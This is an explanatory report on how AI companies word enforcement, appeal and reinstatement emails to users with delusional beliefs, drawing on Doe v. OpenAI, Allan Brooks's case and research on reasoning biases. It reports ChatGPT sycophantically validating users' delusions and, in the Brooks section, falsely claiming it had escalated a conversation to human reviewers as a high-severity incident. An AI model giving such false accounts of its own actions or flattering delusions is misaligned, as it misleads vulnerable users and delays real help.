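# How AI Providers Should Word Enforcement and Reinstatement Messages to Users Showing Delusional Thinking

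## Enforcement messages, delusions and how one can feed the other

Companies that run AI chatbots, such as OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Anthropic (Claude), can block users who break their rules. They notify the user by email or on the login screen, and write again if the user appeals or gets the account back. In this report, "enforcement message" means any message in which a provider tells a user about a warning, suspension, appeal decision or reinstatement. Most are templates sent to many people with little or no change.

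Some of the people who receive these messages hold delusions, and in some cases the delusions grew during long conversations with the same company's chatbot. They can take even a short email as evidence for what they believe, reading a suspension as persecution or an apology for it as an admission that they were right. Nobody seems to have run a trial of how people with delusions read these messages, so the concern about wording rests on individual cases, what psychiatry knows about delusions, and simple probability.

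### From flag to apology

Enforcement usually starts with a flag, a mark that an automated system or a reviewer places on an account or conversation because it may break the rules. Anthropic says it can then warn the user, suspend their access or terminate it. A warning leaves the account open. OpenAI tells users who get a warning to read the policies identified in the notice, change what they are doing and meet any deadline. They can ask for a review if they think the warning is a mistake.

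A suspension locks the user out of their account, temporarily or permanently. OpenAI calls it deactivation and Anthropic calls it a ban. ChatGPT users may first learn of it at the login screen, from the message "You do not have an account because it has been deleted or ...". OpenAI's *Oops! You do not have an account because it has been deleted* directs them to their inbox and junk folder for an explanation. The login message is the same whether the user closed the account or OpenAI did.

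A user may lose access for a reason unrelated to their ideas. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists repeated violations of its usage policy, breaches of the terms of service, and opening an account from an unsupported location. Someone who has spent weeks on a theory that feels world-changing, and then loses access over a location rule, will probably look for the cause in the theory.

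When a user appeals, OpenAI asks for account identifiers and any relevant context about how they used the service. A user who believes they have made a grand discovery can easily use that context to describe it, and may then read the decision as a verdict on the discovery, although the reviewer decided only whether the account had broken a rule. If the provider reverses its decision, it restores access and may apologise. The August 2025 emails at issue in the lawsuit *Doe v. OpenAI* include such an apology.

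Reversals are uncommon. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025, received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans, or about one for every thirty appeals. Those figures don't show how often the company bans people wrongly, since most banned users never appealed. But getting an account back is unusual, and people look for explanations of unusual things. The number of banned accounts has also grown, and Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) puts it at 11.4 million for January to June 2026.

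The chatbot's own replies are separate from enforcement messages. A model writes each reply in response to what the user has just typed, and a single user may read thousands of them. Providers have visibly worked on these replies. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how more than 170 clinicians helped the company change the way ChatGPT answers people who show signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. Its sample reply to a frightened user who believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts tells the user, gently but plainly, that no aircraft can do that. OpenAI does not mention account emails there.

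### What a delusion is

Psychosis is a state in which a person loses contact with reality, often with delusions or hallucinations. A delusion is a false belief that a person holds with great conviction and that contrary evidence does not change. *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions in the two main diagnostic manuals, and this resistance to evidence is central to both. The World Health Organization's manual, ICD-11, adds that the belief must fall outside what the person's culture treats as normal.

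Persecutory and grandiose delusions matter most here. A person with a persecutory delusion believes that others intend to harm, watch or suppress them, while a person with a grandiose delusion believes that they have special powers, importance or discoveries. Delusions of reference are also relevant to templates. *Positive symptoms* (2022), an evidence digest from Neuroscience Research Australia (NeuRA), describes how people with these delusions take neutral events, such as remarks by people on television, as aimed at them personally. An identical email sent to ten thousand accounts is also a neutral event that someone could take this way.

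A delusional spiral is a long exchange with a chatbot in which a user's false beliefs grow stronger. According to Au Yeung and colleagues, most reported spirals begin with everyday use, and the delusions are more often grandiose than persecutory. Hallucinations and disordered speech are rare in these reports, so some researchers prefer "AI-associated delusions" to the popular label "AI psychosis". The evidence so far is mainly press stories and individual case reports.

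### Deciding early and holding on

Jumping to conclusions is the best-studied of the reasoning habits that might explain why delusions form and last. Researchers usually measure it with the beads task. The experimenter shows two jars, one with 85 red beads and 15 blue and the other with the reverse, hides both, and then presents beads one at a time, supposedly from one of the jars. The participant says which jar it is as soon as they feel ready. Dudley, Taylor and colleagues (2015), in *Psychosis, Delusions and the "Jumping to Conclusions" Reasoning Bias*, pooled 33 studies with 1,935 people and found that participants with psychosis decided after about one and a half fewer beads than healthy ones, a difference of about half a standard deviation (g = −0.53, conventionally a medium effect). Between 48% and 60% of people with psychosis decided after one or two beads, but so did about 29% of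 healthy participants.

It is less certain that jumping to conclusions is specific to delusions. McLean, Mattiske and Balzan (2017), in *Association of the jumping to conclusions and evidence integration biases with delusions*, found modestly more jumping among people with schizophrenia who had current delusions than among those who did not (g = 0.33). *Problems in measuring the JTC-bias in patients with psychotic disorders* reports no significant difference between 300 patients (53% jumped) and 51 healthy controls (41%). *Jumping to conclusions and delusional ideation* (2025), a meta-analysis of 42 studies and 7,604 people, found no meaningful link between the bias and scores on delusion questionnaires, though people with current delusions did jump somewhat more than the general population. It seems that people with psychosis decide sooner on average, but that nobody could identify a deluded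 person by this bias.

The other finding is a bias against disconfirming evidence, which affects what happens after a belief has formed. *Fast and slow thinking in distressing delusions* (Ward and Garety, 2019) describes the usual test. Participants get an ambiguous story or picture and rate how plausible several interpretations are. They then receive more information in stages, which undermines an interpretation that seemed plausible at first. Most people lower their rating of that interpretation, but people with the bias lower it less. McLean and colleagues found that the bias was stronger in people with current delusions than in healthy controls (g = 0.56), and stronger in people with schizophrenia who had current delusions than in those who did not (g = 0.31).

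NeuRA graded the second comparison as high-quality evidence, but Samson, Livet and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning and interpretation cognitive biases related to psychotic characteristics*, rated McLean's results on this bias between poor and poor-to-moderate, citing small samples and uncontrolled confounders. The lower grade looks right because the 95% confidence interval on the 0.31 runs from 0.02 to 0.60, so the true difference could be close to zero. Interviews about people's actual delusions give firmer evidence in the same direction, although the questions overlap with the symptom they are meant to explain. Ward and Garety report that about half of people with delusions will not accept that they could be mistaken, and only about a quarter can offer any alternative explanation.

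### How opposite messages can push the same way

None of those experiments used an email from a company. But Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, can show how two messages with opposite content could both strengthen a belief. The rule multiplies the odds a person gives to a belief by a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the new evidence would be if the belief were true than if it were false.

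A user might be 80% sure (odds of 4 to 1) that they have made a discovery so important that someone would want to suppress it. They might also think that a suspension is 2.5 times as likely if important work is being suppressed as if it isn't, and that an apology from the company is three times as likely if they are right as if they are wrong.

| What arrives | User's likelihood ratio | New odds | New confidence |
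|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Suspension only | 2.5 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| Apology only | 3 | 12 to 1 | 92% |
| Suspension, then apology | 2.5 × 3 = 7.5 | 30 to 1 | 97% |

The numbers are invented, and the likelihoods are the user's own estimates. An employee who knows that a faulty filter caused the flag would put both ratios near 1, and a message with a ratio of 1 does not change anyone's belief.

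The table contains no trick, though it can look like one. A consistent reasoner can't count every possible outcome as support. If the user thought an apology had a 30% chance if they were right and a 10% chance if they were wrong, getting the account back without one should lower their confidence from 80% to about 76%. The last row also relies on an unstated step that a careful reader would not take. An apology that attributes the suspension to error removes the reason for treating the suspension as suppression, so the user should undo the first update and their confidence should fall back to 92%. Reaching 97% means keeping an interpretation after later information has undercut it, which is the failure that the disconfirming-evidence task is meant to detect.

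A provider can't control the reader's initial 80% confidence in the belief, but it has some influence over the ratios, because its wording can give the reader reason to think the same message would have come whether or not the belief was true. If the apology's ratio dropped from 3 to 1.2, the apology alone would raise confidence only to 83%.

People who reason well can also be at risk. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated a user who follows Bayes's rule perfectly. The user starts undecided between a true and a false answer to a question. In each round, the user voices an opinion, the chatbot looks at two relevant pieces of data and reports on one, and the user updates their beliefs. Part of the time, the chatbot picks its report impartially. The rest of the time it is sycophantic, picking whatever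 will best support the opinion the user has just voiced, true or not. The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the false answer.

This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. It happened significantly more often when the chatbot was sycophantic a tenth of the time, and in half of the conversations when it was always sycophantic. Each report is weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, but a user who trusts the chatbot and starts at even odds will reach 99% confidence once the reports favoring one side outnumber those favoring the other by twelve.

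Chandra and colleagues then restricted the chatbot to true statements. Spirals became rarer but did not stop, because the chatbot could still choose which truths to mention. Warning the simulated user that the chatbot might be sycophantic also helped but did not solve the problem. When the researchers combined the two measures, the truthful chatbot misled the warned user more often than the lying one did, probably because selective truth is harder to detect.

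The simulation involved a hundred rounds of flattery, with content selected to please the user. A suspension email is different, so the simulation is not direct evidence about enforcement messages. It does show that true statements can feed a false belief, so an enforcement message isn't safe just because every sentence in it is true. It also suggests why even a short email might have a strong influence. A user who has begun to suspect the chatbot of flattery will discount what it says, but may have no such reason to discount an email from the company behind it.

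### How many people, and what a provider can know

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of mental health emergencies related to psychosis or mania (a state of abnormally high energy, often with little sleep and grandiose ideas). ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that was roughly 560,000 people. OpenAI warned that the estimate might "change materially" as its methods improved. Au Yeung and colleagues, who still relied on the figure in August 2026, say that no outsider has validated it and that it can't separate psychosis from AI-associated delusions. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* reports a more general complaint from Steven Adler, who led safety projects at OpenAI until late 2024, that AI companies are more inclined to publish what reflects well on them.

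The number of these people who ever receive an enforcement message is unknown. If the same 0.07% rate applied to the accounts that Anthropic banned in the first half of 2026, about 8,000 of those accounts would belong to such people. This is only an order-of-magnitude guess, because it applies one company's estimate to another's users, and people who get banned may differ greatly from people who don't.

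A provider also can't simply find these users and write to them differently, because it can't diagnose anyone. To call a belief a delusion, a clinician has to judge that it is false, that the person can't be persuaded out of it and that their culture doesn't share it. The clinician will normally talk to the person before deciding, but a provider may have only text, which could just as well be a joke or a draft of a novel. Even the clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI agreed on whether a reply was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time.

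Automated detection can also flag more people wrongly than correctly, a problem OpenAI compares to screening for a rare disease. If 70 of 100,000 users show real signs of psychosis or mania, a detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 63 people correctly and about 1,000 by mistake. A special message for deluded users would therefore go mostly to people who aren't deluded, and the seven users the detector missed would still get the ordinary template.

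## Doe v. OpenAI: the emails of August 2025

In April 2026 a San Francisco woman sued OpenAI as Jane Doe over her ex-boyfriend's use of ChatGPT. He is a 53-year-old Silicon Valley entrepreneur whom the filings call only "the user". In 2025 he had blind-copied her on his correspondence with OpenAI, and her lawyers quote much of it. The case is useful here because it records both a series of enforcement messages and the replies of a man whom a court later found incompetent to stand trial.

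*Complaint* (Moghaddas, 2026), by Doe's lawyer, gives the fullest account. It alleges that after months of heavy use the man became convinced he had invented a cure for sleep apnea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. GPT-4o, the model he was using, allegedly called his work a "remarkable breakthrough", warned him that he had drawn the attention of powerful forces, and treated helicopters near his home as a sign of surveillance.

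These are Doe's allegations, and they remain unproven. She had no access to the user's chats when she sued. Her lawyer reconstructed them from reports the user had generated with ChatGPT and sent to Doe, his descriptions of his conversations, his emails to OpenAI and the changes Doe saw in him.

### His beliefs before the suspension

The user held grandiose and persecutory beliefs well before OpenAI suspended him. *Declaration of Jane Doe* (Doe, 2026) attaches an email of 13 July 2025 in which he wrote that he had feared for his life since February 2022, because his product would make $2 trillion a year in revenue obsolete. By his own account, the fear began nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, though he was writing years later and may have misdated it.

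The same email shows how he interpreted everyday events. He had told an acquaintance that pregnant women were harming their babies, and he was terrified when she then told him she had left the country. Noises in the hall made his heart race. When Doe stopped answering him, his fear grew to include her. He found meaning even in silence, so the email with the least content may not be the safest one for a company to send.

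On 28 July Doe urged him to get an outside perspective, noting that he believed the government was after him. Because he trusted ChatGPT, she also gave him a prompt asking it to check his own email for signs of disturbed thinking. He replied on 2 August that ChatGPT scored him as a "level 10 in sanity" and that it would take nine specialists to replace him. He added that ChatGPT had once told him he was "metabolically broken" but had come to agree with him after thousands of hours of his input. He seems to have treated its early disagreement as an error he had corrected and its later agreement as reliable.

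### The suspension and the refused appeal

On or about 28 August, OpenAI emailed him that it had "identified ongoing activity" in his account that its policies did not permit. It gave the category as "Mass Casualty Weapons" and cut off his access immediately. Moghaddas attributes the flag to an automated system, but in the text quoted in the complaint, OpenAI did not tell him whether software or a person had made the finding, and it cited no conversation, date or example. "Identified" presents the finding as established, where "suspected" would have left room for error, and "ongoing" implies that he had been doing it for some time.

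The label must have baffled the user, who thought he was writing about breathing, and it may have been wrong. A list of files he sent OpenAI a few days later includes titles about a catastrophe of oxygen-starved fetuses and 400 million asphyxiations in the womb every night. Software that looks for discussion of mass death could plausibly flag text like that. Moghaddas argues that the user's arrest in January, over alleged bomb threats and an assault, confirms that OpenAI was right to suspend him. The arrest may show that he was dangerous, but it can't show what he was typing in August.

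He appealed at once. OpenAI replied with what reads like a template, saying that its team was reviewing the details, that it handled appeals case by case, and that it might need some time to complete "the investigation" because of the volume of requests. Most people would skim this, but "investigation" is an unfortunate word to send to someone who believes that the government is after him. OpenAI could have written "review", as it did elsewhere in the same email.

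OpenAI sent its refusal later the same day. It wrote that it had reached its decision after "carefully reviewing your account" and would "no longer consider additional requests to appeal this case". It gave no reason. The user couldn't tell whether someone had reread his conversations or had only confirmed that a flag existed.

The refusal also came sooner than the warning about delays suggested. A trusting reader would assume that the queue was short that day, but a suspicious one could decide that OpenAI had made up its mind beforehand, or that his case was important enough to jump the queue. The complaint quotes no reaction from him to this email, so we can't tell whether he suspected either.

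### The apology

On 29 August OpenAI reversed its decision. It wrote that it had "incorrectly deactivated your account access", apologized for "any inconvenience this may have caused", and told him he should now have "uninterrupted access". It invited him to contact it with any questions and thanked him for his understanding. OpenAI still used the same apology wording in 2026.

"Incorrectly" could mean several things. The software might have misread his chats, in which case he had done nothing wrong. He might have broken a rule, but not badly enough to justify a ban. A reviewer might have skipped a step, leaving it unclear whether he had broken a rule. OpenAI did not mention "Mass Casualty Weapons" in this email, so he had to guess whether it still believed the accusation.

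He also had to guess why OpenAI now considered the decision wrong, a day after reviewing it carefully and declaring it final. The complaint mentions no second appeal that could explain the reversal. Moghaddas writes that a human member of the safety team reviewed the account and decided that the suspension was a "mistake". This may be an inference, because the quoted emails don't use that word or mention an individual reviewer.

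"Inconvenience" is too mild a word for losing a day's use of a paid service when the company has just accused the user in writing of activity involving mass-casualty weapons. A mentally well chemistry teacher who received these two emails would probably find the word annoying too.

The promise of uninterrupted access was inaccurate because OpenAI had restored the account but not the user's paid Pro subscription. Much of the correspondence that followed was about this error. The user wrote to OpenAI's Trust and Safety Team, which handles rule enforcement, to demand an explanation and a "monetary credit". He dismissed the apology as inadequate to the "rigor" of his "scientific oversight".

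Two days later, still without Pro, he wrote again to complain that more than 48 hours had passed since his account had been "accused of Mass Casualty Weapons and blocked". He also linked to what he called "AI scientific research", a report generated with ChatGPT that scored Doe's behavior and gave her full name.

### Login advice for a matter of life or death

OpenAI's reply of 31 August was about logging in. The company told him to make sure he was using "the correct ChatGPT account", asked for a screen recording if the problem continued, and promised to work with him to resolve it.

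This was a reasonable answer to a question about a missing subscription, since someone with two accounts can easily open the wrong one. But he had also asked why OpenAI had suspended him and whether it would compensate him, and had sent the company a hostile report about a named woman. According to the complaint, OpenAI addressed none of this.

His next email was frantic. He begged OpenAI to call him, wrote that "this is a matter of life or death", and said that his work saved lives. He added that he was writing 215 scientific papers, so fast that he didn't have time to read. He then listed dozens of files, some with comments in capitals beside them.

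The reply may have contributed to this, since a man who thought lives depended on his work had asked for help and received a troubleshooting checklist. But the tone was not new, because he had been writing in capitals about mortal fear in July. He also still didn't have his subscription back, which may have contributed too.

Moghaddas also argues that these emails put OpenAI on notice that the user was unwell. This is one of the complaint's better-supported claims because it relies on what the user wrote directly to the company, not on chats that Doe had never seen. OpenAI could have seen that login advice was the wrong response without diagnosing him, and could have passed the message to someone with the authority to review the whole exchange. According to the complaint, it eventually restored his Pro access and did nothing else.

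### Did the apology confirm his beliefs?

Moghaddas argues that OpenAI's apology withdrew the penalty but not the finding behind it, which signaled that only the suspension had been incorrect. Moghaddas also argues that by calling the suspension incorrect, OpenAI told the user that its enforcement had been mistaken, which strengthened his belief that he and ChatGPT were right and everyone else was wrong. Moghaddas (2026) repeats the argument in a request for an emergency court order, *Plaintiff Jane Doe’s Ex Parte Application for a Temporary Restraining Order*, writing that the reinstatement "had the effect of validating his delusions".

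The two points are in tension, because the email gave him little reason to feel cleared if OpenAI left the accusation standing. If he did feel cleared, he must have read the email as withdrawing the accusation. The email was vague enough to let him choose his own reading, which is the only way both points can be true.

His replies give some idea of which reading he chose. He called the suspension an error, as OpenAI had, but he was still angry about the accusation two days later, despite the apology. In the passages quoted in the complaint, he never cites the apology as evidence that his cure works or that he is sane. His demand for money and an explanation could equally have come from a man whose grandiose beliefs the apology had just confirmed or from one who already thought he was a great scientist and had lost a service he was paying for.

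He wrote to OpenAI as an important customer whom it had treated badly. He didn't accuse it of suppressing his work, although that is the obvious worry when a company suspends someone with persecutory beliefs. In November he still treated it as a possible ally. He told it that its platform held the evidence of a century of wrongdoing in medicine, and that it should know about this "at the highest levels". In the same email, he complained that government agencies had answered him with "nothing".

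It is also unclear how much more certain he could have become. If a man is 99% sure of his discovery, an apology with the likelihood ratio of 3 from the earlier example would make him only 99.7% sure (raising the odds from 99:1 to 297:1). An apology could still affect what such a person does, for example by encouraging him to press his claims on more people, and Moghaddas uses the word "emboldened". But the user had already been sending people reports about Doe for months.

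Getting ChatGPT back probably mattered more than the email that announced it. The apology was a few sentences long, and the user estimated that he had spent thousands of hours with the chatbot. He had also used it to produce dozens of reports about Doe, and the suspension interrupted this for about a day. The complaint's first claim is negligent entrustment, which means giving something dangerous to a person who is likely to misuse it. That claim would be much the same if OpenAI had restored the account without writing to him.

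Doe's own filings support this. In the restraining-order application, Moghaddas predicts that the user's release from custody on procedural grounds will also embolden him in the belief that he was right. Nobody apologized to him for the arrest. If a release on a technicality can have that effect, much of the effect must come from the outcome rather than the accompanying words.

How much the wording could have helped depends on whether the flag was right. If the user was using ChatGPT for something connected with mass casualty weapons, OpenAI's mistake was to let him back in, and a better email would not have protected Doe. If the flag was wrong, OpenAI did owe him an apology, and it could have made clear that it was apologizing for a mistaken flag and had not assessed his research. Wording matters most if the flag was wrong, but no public evidence shows whether it was.

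In the Daily Journal's *Lawsuit claims OpenAI model fueled man's violent breakdown* (2026), Robert Tauler, a lawyer outside the case, called the causation "very attenuated". Under California law, Doe has to prove only that OpenAI's negligence was a substantial factor in the harm, not that it was the sole cause. Nathan Mubasher, another outside lawyer, thought the human decision to reactivate the account would be much harder to defend than the chatbot's behavior, because a person had made it "with full information". He was assuming the complaint's account was accurate, and what the reviewer saw is still unknown.

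Someone with access to the chat logs could answer some of these questions. The user had relied on ChatGPT to interpret his breakup with Doe, so he may well have pasted in OpenAI's emails and asked what they meant. If he did, the chatbot's interpretation could have influenced him more than the emails. The logs would also show whether he wrote about his discovery differently after 29 August.

### Two conversation titles

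Much of the case against the August review rests on the titles of two conversations in the user's account, "Violence list expansion" and "Fetal suffocation calculation". In the complaint, Moghaddas writes that the account contained both conversations when OpenAI's reviewer restored it. The Daily Journal repeated the allegation.

The evidence for the titles is a screenshot that the user sent Doe on or about 25 September, nearly four weeks after the review. Later in the complaint, Moghaddas cites the same titles as a sign that the user was getting worse after OpenAI had restored his access. A screenshot from late September can't establish that a reviewer overlooked the conversations in August. They could have begun before the review, though, since the screenshot showed a list of conversations alongside the open one.

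The second title may also be less sinister than it sounds. The law professor Eugene Volokh suggests in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* that it probably refers to the user's theory that sleep apnea in pregnant women suffocates their babies. Volokh calls this guesswork, but the file list supports it because it includes a paper on fetal asphyxiation from maternal sleep apnea.

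"Violence list expansion" has no comparable explanation on the public record. A reviewer who saw that title should at least have opened the conversation.

### The abuse report

On 13 November the user emailed OpenAI under the subject line "CRIMINAL_DISCOVERY". Doe forwarded the email to the company the same day with her own report. She identified him as her ex-boyfriend and stalker, and wrote that he had used ChatGPT to harass her for seven months. He had sent her family, friends and managers one "psychological analysis" that scored her 31.2 out of 120. She warned that such official-looking documents validated his beliefs and made him more extreme, and she asked OpenAI to ban him permanently.

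By her account, the harassment began in April, seven months before November and well before any of the August emails. This is another reason not to attribute too much of it to the apology.

OpenAI support replied the next day in an email signed only "Jomar". The email called her report "extremely serious and troubling" and said OpenAI was "carefully reviewing" it. OpenAI had used the same phrase when it refused the user's appeal in August, a day before it decided that the suspension was incorrect. Doe heard nothing more. Privacy rules might explain why OpenAI didn't tell her what it had decided, but not why the user kept his account, which Moghaddas describes as active and unrestricted until Doe's lawyers intervened in April 2026.

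OpenAI's usage policies prohibited harassment and scoring people by their personal traits. On about 31 August, the user sent the company a clear example of both when he linked to his report on Doe. OpenAI could have warned him that the report broke those rules, and he would have known exactly what he had done. As far as the filings show, OpenAI only ever accused him of breaking its rule on weapons, and it then told him that the resulting suspension was incorrect.

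### The arrest and the restraining order

Doe received threatening voicemails and texts from mid-November to early January. In one voicemail, the user told her she did not have much time to get out of the situation without going to prison or losing the use of her legs. Police arrested him in January 2026, and prosecutors charged him with four felony counts of communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. A court found him incompetent to stand trial and committed him to a mental health facility. The state then took too long to move him there from jail, and on 8 April the court dismissed the charges and ordered his release. Doe sued OpenAI the next day.

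She also asked for an emergency order that would make OpenAI:

- cut off the user's access and check that he had not opened new accounts
- tell her if he tried to get back in
- notify other potential victims and the police of any threats in his chats
- preserve his chat logs and hand them over.

OpenAI agreed to suspend him while it carried out a full review, but did not commit to notifying anyone or handing over the logs.

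On 13 April Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account locked until a hearing on 6 May and to give the logs to Doe's lawyers by 17 April, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The order did not decide whether the allegations were true. California judges weigh both the plaintiff's chances of winning and the harm that waiting could do, and a strong showing on one can offset a weaker showing on the other.

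Bloomberg Government also reports that OpenAI says it suspended the account on 8 April, when it was first informed of the situation. That is hard to reconcile with Doe's November report and the reply she received.

OpenAI objected to the order on free speech grounds. Its lawyers cited *Packingham v. North Carolina*, a 2017 case in which the US Supreme Court struck down a state law that kept registered sex offenders off social media. They argued that barring someone from ChatGPT for every purpose, including looking up information, would be far too broad.

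Volokh, whose research assistant listened to the hearing, agreed on The Volokh Conspiracy that the procedure raised serious First Amendment concerns. The user wasn't a party to the case and had no chance to speak. Volokh saw no First Amendment problem if OpenAI itself chose to ban the user, and he acknowledged that an emergency order might be justifiable for someone who is dangerous and seriously unwell.

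The order also made the enforcement message very hard to write. The user believed that powerful interests opposed his work, and he blamed his ex-girlfriend for much of what had gone wrong. A court was now keeping him off ChatGPT at her request, after a hearing he took no part in. An accurate explanation would sound a lot like persecution however kindly OpenAI phrased it, and a vague one would leave him to guess the rest. What OpenAI told him, if anything, is not public.

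An OpenAI spokesperson quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026) said the company was reviewing the lawsuit and had suspended the relevant accounts. The spokesperson added that OpenAI had continued to improve how ChatGPT recognizes and responds to distress, with help from clinicians. The statement did not address the August emails or the decision to reinstate the account.

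There seems to be no public report of what happened at the 6 May hearing, or of any later ruling or settlement. The case summary on the website of Doe's law firm, Edelson PC, mentions none, but it may predate the hearing, since the newest press item on that page is from April 2026. If OpenAI handed over the chat logs on time, Doe's lawyers have had them since the spring.

### What Doe wants OpenAI to change

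Doe is asking for damages and many changes to how OpenAI operates. OpenAI would have to stop ChatGPT from validating delusions, warn users that it might reinforce delusions, respond promptly to credible reports of stalking and submit to independent audits. Doe also asks that OpenAI not disregard or reverse a safety flag "without documented review and justification", which is the demand most directly relevant to the August emails.

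That rule could improve the emails indirectly, because an employee who has to write down why a flag was wrong could then give the user that explanation. The apology of 29 August gave no explanation, and the rule would not require OpenAI to share one. In the complaint, Moghaddas criticizes OpenAI for restoring access without any "warning or corrective feedback", which is close to objecting to what the email left out. But none of the requested changes covers the wording of suspension or reinstatement emails, so OpenAI could make all of them and still send the same apology to another user.

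## Allan Brooks and others: how users read support replies, limits and model changes

In the emails on the public record, the man in *Doe v. OpenAI* never accuses the company of suppressing his work. Other ChatGPT users have believed that OpenAI was holding a conscious being captive or had killed one. Some have told the company about serious harm and received replies that fit their messages as poorly as the login advice of 31 August 2025 did. The fullest record of such replies comes from Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto.

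All of these cases became public because they went badly. Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026) describes how Etienne Brisson, a co-founder of the support group Human Line, first messaged about 25 people who had posted on Reddit about similar experiences. Ten replied, and six reported a death or a hospitalization. People who weren't bothered by a useless reply, or who slept better after losing access to a chatbot, have little reason to join a support group or file a lawsuit, so the cases can show that a reaction happens but not how often.

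### Three weeks in May 2025

Allan Brooks asked ChatGPT to explain pi in simple terms. Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025), filed in his lawsuit against OpenAI, reproduces parts of the conversation that followed. ChatGPT told him that his ideas about numbers that change over time could be revolutionary, and later that they could break the encryption protecting payments and private messages. Brooks, who had no history of mental illness, spent more than 300 hours on ChatGPT in 21 days.

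Brooks kept doubting his discovery, unlike the many people with delusions who won't accept that they could be mistaken. According to the complaint, he asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, once asking whether the discovery existed only inside the conversation, and ChatGPT reassured him every time.

With ChatGPT's help, Brooks wrote to the US National Security Agency, the Canadian police and other agencies to warn them, but nobody answered. ChatGPT told him that surveillance by at least one security agency was "now probable", and that people weren't replying because the discovery was so serious. According to the complaint, the silence made him more paranoid. But Brooks told Michigan Public that the lack of replies first made him less certain.

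Both accounts can be true if the fear came first and the doubt later. Silence is normally evidence against a discovery like this, because security agencies would want to hear about a real threat to encryption. However, ChatGPT gave him a story in which he should expect silence. A suspension would have fitted that story even better, but the complaint alleges that OpenAI never stopped any of his conversations.

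The episode finally ended when Brooks described the discovery to Google's chatbot, Gemini, which put the chance of its being real at close to zero. He therefore knew the discovery was false by the time he contacted OpenAI. His emails show what OpenAI did with a clear report from someone who had just come out of a delusion, but not how someone reads a company's messages during one.

### Reports that reached nobody

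When Brooks confronted ChatGPT, it first defended the discovery and then conceded that none of it was real. Brooks typed that someone needed to report this to OpenAI immediately. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later read the transcript of more than a million words with Brooks's permission and described what happened next in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025).

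ChatGPT replied that it was "going to escalate this conversation internally right now for review by OpenAI". Brooks was skeptical and asked if that was true. ChatGPT said that his distressed language had automatically triggered a moderation flag and that ChatGPT had also triggered one manually. When he asked about the status of the report a few hours later, ChatGPT answered that the conversation was now "marked for human review as a high-severity incident".

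None of this was true. ChatGPT couldn't send a conversation to a human reviewer. Landymore notes in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* that it also couldn't see whether an automated system had flagged the conversation.

Adler had spent four years at OpenAI and knew how its systems worked, but the messages were so insistent that he began to wonder whether the company had added the feature after he left. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he asked OpenAI, which confirmed that it had not. If he had to check, an ordinary user has little chance of spotting the falsehood from the wording.

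Like Brooks, a Pennsylvania user with dangerously high blood pressure got such a promise, according to a complaint to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that Gizmodo published. The user had asked ChatGPT in April 2025 to save some writing. By the user's account, ChatGPT said that it had escalated the problem to human support, that it was contacting the team every hour, and that the user could rest because help was coming. A false promise like this does harm even if the user never finds out, because someone who believes it has no reason to contact anyone else and may lose time in which they could have reached a real person.

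### A serious report and a reply about settings

Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team himself, to "formally report a deeply troubling experience". He said ChatGPT had convinced him that the fate of the world was in his hands, encouraged him to build science-fiction weapons, and urged him to contact the National Security Agency. He described a severe psychological impact, worried that others might not get out in time, and offered the full transcripts.

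After Brooks went back and forth with an automated screening message, OpenAI told him how to change the name ChatGPT called him and manage what it remembered about him. Brooks asked whether anyone had read his email. He wrote that he was reporting psychological harm, asked OpenAI to pass the matter to its Trust and Safety or legal team, and added, "A canned personalization response is not acceptable." According to Adler, OpenAI sent another generic reply, explaining that chatbots can hallucinate (produce false statements) and suggesting that he give bad answers a thumbs-down.

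A person or program skimming for keywords could have filed the email under complaints about ChatGPT's personality, for which advice about names and memory would make sense. The second template was closer, since ChatGPT had told him false things, but it offered a thumbs-down button, which is a strange response to someone who has just described three weeks of psychological harm.

Brooks heard from a person only after several emails, according to the Tech Justice Law Project complaint. The support agent's written reply was direct, and candid for a company. The agent told him that his experience went beyond ordinary errors and revealed "a critical failure in the safeguards".

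ChatGPT's invented messages addressed Brooks's complaint better than OpenAI's first real emails did. ChatGPT had listed psychological harm and false technical validation among the reasons for its imaginary report, which is roughly what he was complaining about. Nothing in OpenAI's early emails was specific to what he had written.

Adler advises AI companies to be clear about what their chatbots can and can't do, staff their support teams appropriately, and use the safety tools they already have. He tested one of Brooks's conversations with classifiers that OpenAI had helped develop and publish. They flagged about 83% of more than 200 ChatGPT messages for over-validating him and about 91% for affirming that he was unique. Rates varied in his other conversations, but Brooks had offered the transcripts, and a support agent who saw figures like these beside his email would probably not have mistaken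 it for a question about settings.

### Why a false promise weakens a true one

The invented reports and the misdirected emails need different fixes. A support team can't stop the model from making promises on the company's behalf, so OpenAI has to train or constrain it not to. Getting a serious email to someone who can answer it depends on staffing and routing. If OpenAI had fixed only the chatbot, Brooks would have reached the support team sooner but received the same advice about his name. The Pennsylvania user would still have been waiting for a call that no one was going to make if OpenAI had fixed only the support team.

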